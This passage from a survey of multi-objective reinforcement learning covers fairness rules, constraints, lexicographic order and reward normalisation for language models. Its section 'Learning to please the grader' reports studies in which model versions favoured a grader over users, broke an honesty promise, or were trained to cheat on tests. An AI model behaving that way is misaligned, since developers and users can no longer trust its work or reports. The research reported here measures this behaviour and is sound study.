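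A designer who doesn't want to pick any of these formulas can use Lorenz dominance, a weaker test that Hayes and colleagues describe. It sorts each policy's returns from lowest to highest, takes running totals, and compares those totals by Pareto dominance. A policy with returns (10, 0) has running totals (0, 10), and one with returns (4, 4) has running totals (4, 8). Neither dominates the other, so the owner still has to choose between a larger total and a more equal split.

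### Thresholds

A threshold rule counts how many objectives reach their targets. It fits cases where the outcome changes sharply at a particular value, such as a lethal dose or a legal limit. If Ana and Ben each need 5 tonnes to repay a loan, dividing the water bankrupts both, while giving it all to one of them saves that person.

If the planner chose 5 tonnes only because it is a round number, the same rule leaves one farmer with nothing to avoid two harvests that miss the target by a fifth. Lowering the target to 4 reverses the choice. Skalse and Abate propose smooth thresholds, which give partial credit for near misses, but these don't necessarily favour the equal division. With the usual S-shaped curve centred on 5, harvests of 10 and 0 score 1 in total and two harvests of 4 score less than 1, however gentle the slope. The curve gets steeper as the harvest grows towards 5, so concentrating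 the water on one farm gives a higher total score.

Vamplew and colleagues discuss a different use of targets, for agents that should stop once they have enough. An agent that gathers resources might receive u = −|ω − G|, where ω is the amount it needs and G is its return. This removes the incentive to take everything, which may be useful when maximisation is dangerous. But the formula penalises overshooting and undershooting equally, so with a target of 5 tonnes, a harvest of 10 tonnes is as bad as no harvest.

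### Lexicographic order

Under a lexicographic order, no gain in a lower objective can make up for any loss in a higher one. Few people would accept this between Ana and Ben, since it would rank (10, 0) above (9.99, 1000). It is more plausible when the higher objective is safety and the lower one is convenience.

Shakerinava and colleagues compare lexicographic order, a penalty and a constraint, using the example of a robot that must reach a target on the far side of a danger zone. The cost is the length of the path, and the risk is the share of the path inside the zone. With lexicographic order, the robot walks all the way round the zone. A robot that minimises cost + λ × risk takes a shorter path that cuts through part of it. A robot with an upper limit on risk may go round the zone or cut through it, depending on the limit.

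The lexicographic robot would also walk round if the detour were a hundred kilometres long and lowered the risk by one in a billion. This matters in practice because an agent that learns from experience only has estimates of risk, and two estimates are almost never exactly equal. The ranking may then depend on noise in the safety estimates, and the lower-priority objective may never count. The designer can treat risks within some margin as tied, but that permits a small trade-off. It can also make the ranking inconsistent, because policy X may tie with Y on safety, and Y with Z, while X is safer than Z by more than the margin.

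### Constraints

Another option is to maximise one objective, V₁, under the constraint that another stays at or above a limit, V₂ ≥ c. This choice assumes that everybody is entitled to the minimum and that beyond it only the main objective matters. Budgets and legal limits often have this form.

The result can be very sensitive to the limit. If Ben must get at least 4 tonnes, the system divides the water. If the minimum is 4.1, only (0, 10) meets it, and Ana loses her whole harvest. If the minimum is 11, no policy meets it, and the designer needs another rule to decide what to do.

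Vamplew and colleagues give an example in which a hard limit is too strict. A mining company has contracts to deliver fixed amounts, but its managers might break them if a risky excavation could be profitable enough. They suggest subtracting the contractual penalty and an estimate h of the damage to the company's reputation from the reward, training a policy for each of several values of h, and letting the managers choose. This is sensible when the managers would accept a breach for enough profit.

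A penalty is a risky way to enforce a strict limit. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) points out that a learning algorithm may choose a solution that discriminates strongly, however large the penalty for discrimination is. In the paper's experiments with little data, heavily penalised solutions discriminated when applied to new cases. This can happen even if a solution shows no discrimination on the training data. A constraint checked only on the same small sample could fail in the same way, so the limit needs a margin for sampling error.

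### Fair chances and fair outcomes

Now let the irrigation system toss a coin at the start of the season and give the winner all the water. As noted earlier, this averages (5, 5) and so beats (4, 4) for both farmers. Whether the coin toss is better overall depends on when the designer applies the utility function:

SER = u(E[G]) and ESR = E[u(G)]

Here G is the vector of returns from one run, and E is the average over runs. The coin toss scores min(5, 5) = 5 by SER under maximin. It scores 0 by ESR, because one farmer gets nothing whichever way the coin lands. Dividing the water scores 4 by both criteria.

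SER therefore measures whether people have fair chances, and ESR whether they get fair outcomes. SER is reasonable if people actually receive the average, for example because Ana and Ben pool their grain or can save for bad years. If one failed season would bankrupt either of them, ESR is better. Hayes and colleagues make the same distinction with a commuter. If the employer is flexible, early days can make up for late ones and SER is appropriate, but if every late arrival brings a fine, each journey matters separately.

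SER and ESR can also disagree under softer rules than maximin. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example using Nash social welfare. Under SER, the best policy is a coin toss between two lopsided actions, which scores log 25 against log 16 for a balanced action. Under ESR, the coin toss scores only log 9 and the balanced action is best.

ESR can also miss a difference in fairness. Any utility function that treats Ana and Ben alike gives (10, 0) and (0, 10) the same score, so a coin toss between them scores the same under ESR as favouring Ana every time, although most people would call the coin toss fairer. Kim and colleagues propose a more general objective, G(E[F(R)]), that can account for both kinds of fairness. Here R is the return vector of a run, F transforms it, and G (a function here, not the return) combines the averages. If F takes the square root of each harvest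 and G takes the minimum, favouring Ana scores 0, the coin toss 1.58 and the equal division 2.

The length of a run also matters. If one run covers two seasons, the farmers can take turns. The next table shows maximin scores for this case. Its last column applies maximin to each season separately and adds the results.

| Policy | SER | ESR | Season by season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour Ana twice | 0 | 0 | 0 |
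| Toss one coin, favour the winner twice | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Take turns | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Divide the water twice | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Taking turns is fair to both farmers without randomness, provided they can wait a season. The survey discusses a similar 1982 example by White, where the rewards available at every step are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Alternating between (3, 0) and (0, 3) is better on both objectives than always taking (1, 1) if the discount factor exceeds 0.5. With the harvests used here, the discount factor would have to exceed two thirds.

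In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) argue that one problem can involve all three timescales. In their example, three workers share three jobs with different toxic exposures over a 30-day month. A high dose can cause harm within a day, and smaller doses can do so over a month or years. The policy they trained for ESR rotated the jobs and kept everyone near the monthly limit, though it sometimes exceeded the daily one. The policy for SER protected the two most experienced workers and sacrificed the third. A policy trained on all three timescales sacrificed that worker even more.

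The experiment is weak evidence about SER and ESR themselves, because each policy came from a different training algorithm. The utility function for monthly doses adds up one S-shaped score per worker. Three workers exactly at the limit score 1.5 in total, while two safe workers and one sacrificed worker score nearly 2. Random variation within a month is too small to reverse this ranking under ESR, so the rotating policy was probably not the best even by its own criterion. The S-shaped curve seems to be the main cause of the sacrifice, for the same reason that smooth thresholds score (10, 0) above (4, 4). Mertens and colleagues conclude that the employer needs more staff or better protection, which changing the combining rule cannot provide.

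### What random policies change

If the designer allows random policies, they can mix any two policies in any proportion. The possible averages then form a convex shape, with no dents in its boundary. Mixing can achieve (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) on both objectives, so (4, 4) is no longer Pareto optimal by averages. Every Pareto-optimal average is now best under some choice of weights, although it may be tied. A designer can therefore find the best deterministic policies for all possible weights and mix them to get every other Pareto-optimal average.

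Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, prove that little mixing is needed when the objectives are long-run averages. The corners of the shape are deterministic policies, and policies at neighbouring corners differ in only one state. If the rule for combining K objectives gives a higher score for any improvement, at least one best policy mixes at most K deterministic policies. So it matters that weighted sums can't find (4, 4) only if the designer forbids random policies or judges single runs.

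There can be good reasons to forbid random policies. Hayes and colleagues would never consider a reservoir policy that might, by chance, open the gates and flood a town, however good its other outcomes. Using ESR would also rule out that policy if the loss assigned to a flood were large enough. A ban on randomness would also exclude harmless policies, such as a coin toss between two farmers.

Random policies also show how much maximin depends on units. If Ben's harvest is measured in sacks, the two extreme policies give (10, 0) and (0, 100). Under SER, maximin then equalises the two average numbers by choosing the policy that favours Ana ten times as often as the one that favours Ben.

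### Remembering past reward

Standard algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which calculates the value of a state from the next reward and the value of the next state:

V(s) = max over actions of E[r + γV(s′)]

The two equations for the can robot had this form for a fixed policy. The equation relies on past rewards not affecting which continuation is best. This holds under a weighted sum, because adding the same past rewards to two totals never changes which total is higher. Under most non-linear rules, past rewards can change which continuation is best. The survey gives the example of an agent whose utility is the minimum of its two reward totals, and which must choose between rewards of (4, 4) and (0, 5) at the end of a run.

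| Rewards so far | Total utility after (4, 4) | Total utility after (0, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | min(7, 7) = 7 | min(3, 8) = 3 |
| (5, 0) | min(9, 4) = 4 | min(5, 5) = 5 |

The state is the same in both rows but the best action is different, so an agent that sees only the state can't choose the best action in both.

In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, Vamplew and Foale (2026) calculate how much forgetting lowers an agent's score in another small example. One of two objectives, picked at random, receives 4, and the agent then decides which objective receives the next 4. An agent that remembers which objective received the first 4 always ends with (4, 4), for an ESR score of 4 under maximin. An agent that doesn't remember guesses wrong half the time, for an ESR score of 2.

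The usual remedy, as for the risk-averse owner in the previous section, is to add the rewards collected so far to the state. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that maximising average welfare per run then becomes an ordinary problem with a single reward. Kim and colleagues then reward the agent with the change in utility at each step, as Bowling and colleagues do for whole histories. The enlarged state makes learning harder, because the agent may reach the same situation with many different reward histories.

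Another drawback, which Vamplew and Foale point out, is that an agent whose policy depends on past rewards must keep receiving them after training, whereas an ordinary agent no longer needs them. Robots often train with motion-capture systems or thermal cameras that measure the reward, and these may not be available where the robot works. The designer can train a model to predict the rewards, but this only helps if the agent also learns its policy with the predictions. In their example, the model predicts the average, (2, 2), when the true reward was (4, 0) or (0, 4). A policy trained on true rewards then scores 2, while one trained on the predictions could take a safer route worth (3, 3). The agent doesn't need to remember past rewards in some special cases, such as when all rewards arrive at the end of a run.

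Under SER, the value of an action depends on the policy's averages over all runs, including runs that never reach the state in question, so the agent can't improve its policy one state at a time. But it may not need memory if it can randomise. In the example with two gifts of 4, an agent that tosses a coin for the second gift averages (4, 4), which under SER is as good as remembering.

### Lexicographic and constrained policies compared

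Lexicographic order is non-linear, but as with weighted sums, adding the same past rewards to two totals never reverses their order. This helps to explain why lexicographic problems always have a deterministic, stationary policy that is best from every starting state. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a policy is optimal from every start exactly when it chooses, in each state, only actions with the lexicographically best long-run value. The same holds for ordinary MDPs, with "lexicographically best" replaced by "highest".

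Constrained problems may need a random policy, as with the can robot's limit on rescues. If the irrigation system must give Ben at least 4 tonnes on average and otherwise maximise Ana's harvest, it should send all the water to Ana with probability 0.6 and to Ben with probability 0.4. Their average harvests are then 6 tonnes for Ana and 4 for Ben. The survey reports a 1995 result by Feinberg and Shwartz that, with M constraints, the policy has to randomise at most M times and can be deterministic and stationary after some point.

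The best policy can also depend on where runs begin. Suppose that in wet years, rain gives Ben 4 tonnes before the system reaches the same decision. If every year is wet, the system can send all its water to Ana. If half the years are wet, and the system can't observe which are wet when it decides, it should send her the water with probability 0.8, even though the situation looks the same in both cases. A lexicographic system that puts Ben first would send him the water every time.

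This difference matters after deployment because the mix of starting situations can change. A lexicographic policy stays optimal when that happens, and an engineer can check it state by state, but a constrained policy may break its limit. For example, if the wet years stop, a system that still sends Ana the water with probability 0.8 gives Ben an average of only 2 tonnes.

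## Training one agent on several objectives

Once a designer has a rule for combining the objectives, the agent can learn the policy that is best under it. Or it can learn several policies, each best under a different version of the rule, and people can choose between them later.

### One policy or several

Hayes and colleagues recommend a single policy when the designer knows the user's utility function and doesn't expect it to change. Several policies are better when the function is unknown, likely to change or too hard to write down. The operators of a wind farm, for example, want a lot of power and little wear on the turbines. They can't yet predict how a control strategy affects maintenance costs, so they don't know how to weigh wear against power and would do better to look at several strategies.

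Many designers instead guess a single reward, train the agent, watch what it does and adjust the reward until the behaviour is acceptable. Hayes and colleagues object that the designer never sees what other rewards would have produced. They cite two studies of a wet clutch, a machine part that should engage quickly and smoothly. In the earlier study, researchers trained a controller on one reward and got acceptable results. In the later one, researchers tried several utility functions on the same task, and some of the resulting policies were better.

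The policies to choose from should form a coverage set, which contains a best policy for every utility function the user might have. The can robot has six deterministic policies that depend only on its battery level. If its owner will use a weighted sum but hasn't set the penalty for a rescue, two of the six are enough: the cautious policy for penalties above 0.76 of a can, and constant searching for lower ones. A wider range of utility functions requires a larger set. Ana and Ben's irrigation system must also keep the equal division, (4, 4), in its set if the farmers might choose maximin and won't accept a random policy.

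The user can pick from a small set by reading a table of returns. For large sets, Hayes and colleagues describe a method that fits a statistical model of the utility function to the user's comparisons between pairs of outcomes.

### Q-learning with vector values

Q-learning, the method behind Littman's first soccer player, stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and choosing the best-looking actions afterwards. With several objectives, each estimate becomes a vector. For a weighted sum with weights w, the agent repeats four steps:

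1. In state s, take the action a with the highest weighted sum w · Q(s, a), or occasionally a random action, so as to keep exploring.
2. Observe the reward vector r and the next state s′.
3. Find the action a* with the highest weighted sum w · Q(s′, a*) in the next state.
4. Move the old estimate part of the way towards the new evidence:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γQ(s′, a*) − Q(s, a)]

The step size η, between 0 and 1, controls how far the estimate moves. Suppose the can robot searches with a high battery, collects two cans and ends up with a low battery. It estimates that recharging now leads to 12 cans and no rescues, and that searching again leads to 13 cans and 2 rescues. If a rescue counts as a loss of three cans, recharging scores 12 and searching scores 7, so the update uses the estimate for recharging. The new evidence is 2 + 0.9 × 12 = 12.8 cans and no rescues. If the old estimate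 was 10 cans and 1 rescue, and η is 0.1, the new estimate is 10.28 cans and 0.9 rescues.

Multiplying every term of the update by w gives ordinary Q-learning on the weighted reward, so the two methods learn the same behaviour. The vector version uses more memory but keeps a separate estimate for each objective, so the robot can rescore its options when the weight given to rescues changes. But these estimates are still based on the robot making its old choices at later steps, so it needs more training to correct them.

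Pareto Q-learning (Van Moffaert and Nowé, 2014) keeps a set of return vectors for each action and discards those that others dominate, so a single training run yields many policies. Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) note in *Adaptive Alignment* that this makes the policies easy to compare, but that finding the actions that reproduce a chosen return vector takes a lot of computation.

### Why greedy choices fail when the environment is random

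Suppose we replace the weighted sum in this algorithm with a non-linear utility function u, such as the smaller of the two harvests. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) stress in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that such a function applies to the return accumulated over a run, not to the reward at each step. The agent could therefore remember its rewards so far and pick the action with the highest u(rewards so far + Q(s, a)), but this can still fail when outcomes depend partly on chance.

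Suppose the irrigation system can divide the water, for harvests of (4, 4), or open a faulty gate that sends all of it to one farm at random, for harvests of (10, 0) or (0, 10). The estimate for the gate is the average, (5, 5), so the greedy agent opens it, and each season one farm or the other harvests nothing. The agent applies the utility function to the average harvests, which is wrong if the owner judges single runs.

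Averaging first is right if the owner judges averages over many runs, but the greedy agent can fail in that case too. Suppose rain gives Ana 8 tonnes in half of all years and gives Ben 8 tonnes in the other half. Each year, the system can add either 4 tonnes to the harvest of the farmer who had no rain or 6 tonnes to the other farmer's harvest. In any one year, the smaller harvest is 4 tonnes if the system helps the dry farm and 0 if it doesn't, so the greedy agent helps the dry farm.

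| Situation | Greedy choice | Score | Better choice | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty gate, owner judges single runs (ESR) | Open the gate | 0 | Divide the water | 4 |
| Uneven rain, owner judges averages (SER) | Help the dry farm | 6 | Help the wet farm | 7 |

In the rain example, a bad year for Ana makes up for a bad year for Ben, but an agent that looks at one year at a time can't take this into account.

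For single runs, the remedy is to put the running totals into the state and pay the agent the utility of the whole run. For averages, the agent can adjust its whole policy at once by following the slope of u:

∇u(V) = Σ (∂u/∂Vᵢ) ∇Vᵢ

Here ∇ is the direction of change in the policy's parameters that raises a quantity fastest. The derivatives ∂u/∂Vᵢ act as weights that the agent recalculates as its averages change. Under Nash social welfare, for example, the weights are 1/Vᵢ, so if Ana averages 8 tonnes and Ben 2, an extra tonne for Ben counts four times as much as one for Ana.

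### Training for every set of weights

The simplest way to build a coverage set for weighted sums is to train one policy for each of many combinations of weights. With weights in steps of 0.1, this takes 11 training runs for two objectives, 286 for four, and 92,378 for ten. Vamplew and colleagues report that most research uses two to four objectives, and point out that one well-known psychological theory lists ten basic human values.

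A better method picks each new weight using the policies found so far. Suppose someone repairs the leaky channel, so that dividing the water now gives (6, 6). Let w be the weight on Ana's harvest.

1. Train at the extremes. This finds (10, 0) at w = 1 and (0, 10) at w = 0.
2. Find the weight at which neighbouring policies tie. Here it is w = 0.5, where both score 5.
3. Train at that weight. The agent finds (6, 6), which scores 6, so the designer adds it to the set.
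4. Repeat for each new tie. The new policy ties with its neighbours at w = 0.6 and w = 0.4. Training there finds nothing better, so the search ends after five runs.

The designer doesn't need to try the weights in between. The best achievable score is a convex function of w, so if no new policy beats those already found at any tie or at either end, none beats them in between. This assumes that every run finds the true optimum. With the leaky channel, the same search would stop after three runs and, like any search over weighted sums, would never find (4, 4).

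An option that needs less computation is to train one neural network that takes the weights as an extra input and estimates Q(s, a, w). The designer draws new weights at random for each run, and the agent acts on them. The agent stores every reward as a vector, so it can later rescore past experience under different weights and learn from it again. After training, a user changes the agent's behaviour by changing the input weights. However, the best policy can change abruptly with a small change in the weights. The can robot should search constantly when the penalty for a rescue is 0.75 of a can and be cautious when it is 0.77, and a network that varies smoothly with its inputs may fail to separate the two policies.

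### Training with priorities and limits

For lexicographic orders, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues published a family of algorithms in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their version of Q-learning keeps separate estimates Q₁, Q₂ and so on, in order of priority. In each state the agent does the following:

1. Find the highest value of Q₁ and keep every action within a small margin τ of it.
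2. Among the actions that remain, keep those within a margin of the highest Q₂.
3. Continue to the last objective and choose from whatever is left.

The agent uses the same filter to pick a* when it updates its estimates. Suppose a robot estimates injury probabilities of 0.10%, 0.12% and 5% for three actions, and the margin τ is 0.05%. It drops the third action and picks whichever of the other two collects more cans. The margin keeps noise in the estimates from deciding every choice, but the agent can give up as much as τ at every step. With γ at 0.9, these losses can total up to 10τ over a run.

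Skalse, Hammond and colleagues also train policies directly. The agent maximises the first objective, then maximises the second while keeping the first within a margin of the best level it reached. This turns a lexicographic problem into a series of constrained ones, which the agent can solve with Lagrange multipliers.

To maximise J₁ subject to J₂ ≥ c, where J₁ and J₂ are average returns, the designer introduces a multiplier λ ≥ 0 and defines

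L = J₁ + λ(J₂ − c)

Training alternates between two updates. The agent changes its policy to raise L, treating λ as fixed, which is ordinary learning on the reward r₁ + λr₂. Then the multiplier changes:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(c − J₂))

The penalty weight rises while the policy violates the limit and falls when the policy is within it, so the designer doesn't have to guess the right weight.

Suppose Ben must average at least 4 tonnes and the system otherwise maximises Ana's harvest. The best policy sends all the water to Ana when λ is below 1 and to Ben when λ is above 1. With η = 0.05, training continues from λ = 0.75 as follows.

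| Round | λ | Who gets the water | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | Ana | +0.2 |
| 2 | 0.95 | Ana | +0.2 |
| 3 | 1.15 | Ben | −0.3 |
| 4 | 0.85 | Ana | +0.2 |
| 5 | 1.05 | Ben | −0.3 |

The multiplier is then back at 0.75 and the cycle repeats. Ana gets the water in three rounds out of five, which matches the best random policy for this constraint, 0.6 to 0.4. But no single round meets the limit and gives Ana any water. Deploying only the last policy would give one farmer all the water, so an engineer has to save the policies and mix them, or train a policy that can randomise. The method also breaks the limit during training, so it can't be used to learn on real farms if a breach would do serious harm.

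### Reviewing behaviour and switching policy

A coverage set is also useful after deployment. In what Hayes and colleagues call the review-and-adjust scenario, the user picks a policy, watches how it behaves and, if dissatisfied, picks another from the set. The robot's owner might start with constant searching, get tired of rescuing it and switch to the cautious policy without retraining.

Harland and colleagues propose that the agent do the reviewing itself. It starts with the policy most likely to suit the user, or one that suited the same user before. After each interaction, it reads the user's reaction, such as a facial expression or tone of voice, and estimates which objective caused it. In one version, the estimated preference for each objective shifts in proportion to the strength of the reaction and to the gap between the observed reward and an ideal one. The agent then either switches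 to the policy that best fits the new estimate or moves one step towards that policy along the Pareto front. Small steps look steadier to the user but take longer when preferences have changed a lot. Their earlier agent, from 2023, also apologised when it detected displeasure.

*Adaptive Alignment* contains no experiments, and the step that most needs testing is how the agent interprets people's reactions. A frown at a cleaning robot might be about the noise, the dirt or a phone call. Harland and colleagues acknowledge that automatic self-review could hide problems from people, and they suggest that the agent explain its changes. They also note that the agent adjusts only after it has done something unwelcome, so it may need to make amends to the user as well as behave better. Adjusting after the fact is tolerable for a noisy vacuum cleaner, but the irrigation system could bankrupt Ben before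 it learned from his reaction.

Switching may also have costs. Hayes and colleagues give the example of military purchasing, where a government that changes plans pays to cancel orders and retrain staff. Switching doesn't help if the objective that matters is missing from the set. Repeated complaints that no policy resolves would suggest that an objective is missing.

### Language models with several reward models

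Developers often fine-tune a language model by asking people to compare pairs of answers. They train a reward model to predict these comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to raise the predicted reward. A refusal to say which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, for example, is harmless but unhelpful. People who compare answers on overall quality have to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness, and the developer can't easily change the trade-off in their judgements. If the developer trains a separate reward model for each of the two, they can see both scores and decide how much each one counts.

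Vamplew and colleagues review several methods from 2023 and 2024 that work this way. One trained separate reward models for factual accuracy, relevance and completeness and added up their scores with fixed weights. Another balanced 19 objectives, including honesty, verbosity and safety, with weights that depended on the context. Others carried over the idea of a coverage set. Wang and colleagues conditioned a model on the weights, much like the network Q(s, a, w), and tested it on three qualities of text summaries. Ramé and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a model for each objective and then averaged the copies' parameters:

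θ = w₁θ₁ + … + wₙθₙ

Training a separate copy of the model on each objective and averaging the copies' parameters takes ten training runs for ten objectives, instead of one for each of 92,378 combinations of weights. A user can then change the weights without further training. However, a model's behaviour isn't a linear function of its parameters, so averaging a helpful copy and a harmless copy may not give the best compromise between helpfulness and harmlessness.

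### How a summed reward can hide an objective

More recent work has looked at what happens to several rewards inside the training algorithm. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which many developers use, samples a group of answers to the same question and scores each one. It converts the scores into advantages by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

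Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. With several rewards, the usual approach is to add them and then normalise the sum.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *GDPO* that adding up the rewards before normalising them discards information. Take two answers and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If the first answer gets neither reward and the second gets one, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second answer gets both rewards, the advantages are the same, so training pushes no harder towards an answer that meets both objectives. GDPO instead normalises each reward separately, adds up the results and rescales them over the whole batch. Before that rescaling, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 when the second answer gets one reward, and −1.41 and 1.41 when it gets both.

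Normalising the sum can also hide an objective altogether. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into programs, points out that a high-variance reward can dominate the total even when the others have substantial weights. Suppose a helpfulness score runs from 0 to 10 and a harmlessness score is 0 or 1. The table gives invented scores for four answers.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Advantage, sum normalised | Advantage, each normalised |
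|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | −1.24 | −0.66 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 1.01 | −0.34 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | −0.34 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.89 |

Training with the sum reinforces the harmful answer most, while separate normalisation discourages that answer and favours the most helpful of the harmless ones. The problem with the sum is the same as with measuring Ben's harvest in sacks, and a larger weight on harmlessness would also fix it.

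Advocates of separate normalisation tend to leave out a drawback. Dividing by the standard deviation gives each reward a different weight for every question, depending on how much the sampled answers happen to vary. If all four answers are almost equally harmless, GDPO inflates the tiny differences between them until they count as much as helpfulness. As a result, the model generally no longer maximises any fixed weighted sum of the rewards. *BalCapRL* (2026), on image captions, proves that summing first gives the same advantages to different combinations of rewards with equal totals, and treats this as lost information. But if the weights reflect what the model's owner wants, equal totals should count equally. GDPO doesn't always tell such answers apart either. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three answers each earn one of two rewards, and the separate advantages are not zero but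 cancel exactly when added with equal weights.

The experiments nevertheless favour GDPO. Liu and colleagues trained small models to call software tools, solve mathematics problems and write code. On AIME, a mathematics competition, GDPO's accuracy was up to 6.3% higher than GRPO's for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and up to 2.3% higher for one with 4 billion, and more of its answers stayed within the length limit. In the mathematics task, GRPO's correctness score started to fall after about 400 training steps, while GDPO's kept rising. Liu and colleagues also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. Over five runs of the tool-calling task, this version matched GDPO's gains in correctness, but the model did not learn the required format. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so correctness may have outweighed format.

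Liu and colleagues found that even with GDPO, a model may concentrate on whichever reward is easiest to obtain, whatever the weights. They then gave the easy reward only when the answer reached a threshold on the hard one, for example rewarding brevity only if the answer was correct. Models trained this way did better on the prioritised objective than models trained with a larger weight on it. The rule resembles a lexicographic order with a threshold. It also shares a weakness with other thresholds, because the model learns almost nothing about brevity while correct answers are still rare.

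*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) shows that objectives can improve unevenly when a model is trained on their average. Its 35-billion-parameter model learned to predict how software environments respond to an agent, and its reward was the mean of five scores. Over 440 training steps, consistency rose by 0.29, from 2.81 to 3.10, while quality rose by 0.11. Format and quality made 90% of their gains within 90 steps, while consistency and realism took about 250. Factuality had the lowest score throughout. The developers saw these differences because they tracked the five scores separately.

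### Learning to please the grader

Every reward in these methods comes from a grader, such as a reward model or a program that runs tests. A model may learn to do what the grader rewards instead of what its developers want, and its behaviour looks the same either way as long as the two agree.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to test whose preferences a model follows. They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another; in the other copy's, the preferences are reversed. If the two copies then write different code, the difference shows whether the model follows the grader or the users. Documents about the grader alone didn't work, because a model might conclude that users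 want the same thing. To check the method, they trained three models, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target each time.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers. The results changed little when the grader wasn't one of the two parties. In another test, the model had to break a promise of honesty to finish a task. A late version broke it 87% of the time if its documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they described one that rewards honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time. Both early figures were well below the rate before the model read any documents, probably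 because all the documents mentioned honesty, so the gap between the two conditions is more informative than either figure alone. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a small replication, compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect.

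One explanation for such changes treats training as a kind of natural selection. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), each batch of GRPO training strengthens a behaviour in proportion to π × Ā, where π is the share of answers that show the behaviour and Ā is their average advantage. A behaviour in 1% of answers therefore gains a tenth as much as an equally rewarded one in 10%. In the report, starting frequency and average advantage together predict a behaviour's later frequency better than starting frequency alone.

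Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more diverse training is one such pressure, making reward-seeking more likely. If training covers a hundred environments instead of one, a trick that earns reward in only one of them gets a hundredth of the practice, while working out what the grader rewards helps in all of them. The evidence so far is a toy model in which reward-seeking can start out rarer and still become dominant if training is more diverse.

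Neither Højmark and colleagues nor van der Weij and colleagues set out to compare one reward with several, so their work gives no reason to expect that separate rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness would make a model less inclined to please its graders. The o3 study compares stages of training and the parties a model might try to please, and the framework measures training pressures in general. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with a summed reward and one with separately normalised rewards, and then apply the method of Højmark and colleagues to both.

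## Setting the weight on an ethical objective

An ordinary learning algorithm can train an agent on a weighted sum, but somebody must first choose the weights. If one objective is ethical and its weight is slightly too small, the agent will break a rule whenever that pays well enough. A robot sent to buy something, for example, should never steal it, however long the queue. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (2021), describe a procedure that calculates a large enough weight, so that the designer doesn't have to guess. They call it ethical embedding, and it has four steps:

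1. Write the moral value as rewards for praiseworthy acts and penalties for violations.
2. Find the policies that are best for some weight on these ethical rewards.
3. Pick out the ethically best of these policies and calculate the weight above which it is optimal.
4. Train an ordinary agent on the weighted sum.

### Writing a moral value as rewards

The format for the first step comes from the group's earlier paper, *A Structural Solution to Sequential Moral Dilemmas* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020), which splits a moral value into norms and an evaluation function. Each norm makes an action obligatory, permitted or prohibited under a given condition and sets a penalty for breaking the norm. The evaluation function scores how praiseworthy each action is. It is separate from the norms because some actions are good to do but not wrong to omit. The two parts must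 be consistent, so a prohibited action can't score as praiseworthy.

The agent then has three rewards: R₀ for its task, Rₙ for violations, which is never positive, and Rₑ for praiseworthy acts, which is never negative. An ethical policy does as well as any policy can on both Rₙ and Rₑ. An ethical-optimal policy also earns the highest task return of all the ethical policies, so ethics has lexicographic priority over the task. The ethical weight w is large enough if every policy that maximises the return from

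R₀ + w(Rₙ + Rₑ)

is ethical-optimal.

### Calculating the weight

Suppose an agent has three policies, whose returns on task and ethics are (10, 0), (8, 3) and (5, 4). The last is ethically best. It beats a policy with task return T and ethical return E if 5 + 4w > T + wE, which means

w > (T − 5) / (4 − E)

For the policy with returns of (5, 4) to score higher than the one with (10, 0), the weight on the ethical objective must be above 1.25. To score higher than (8, 3) as well, it must be above 3. Suppose there is a fourth policy with returns of (6, 3.99). Its task return is 1 higher than that of (5, 4) and its ethical return is only 0.01 lower, so the weight must now be above 100.

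| Policy (task, ethics) | Score at w = 1 | Score at w = 4 | Score at w = 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| (8, 3) | 11 | 20 | 311 |
| (5, 4) | 9 | 21 | 409 |
| (6, 3.99), added later | 9.99 | 21.96 | 408.99 |

The fourth policy could be the third one plus a shortcut that gains one point but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a violation that lowers the ethical score by 10. If the chance were one in a million, the weight would have to exceed 100,000 for the agent to reject the shortcut. A weight that large is needed only if ethics must have strict priority. A designer who would accept the shortcut can set the weight at 4, and the agent will take it.

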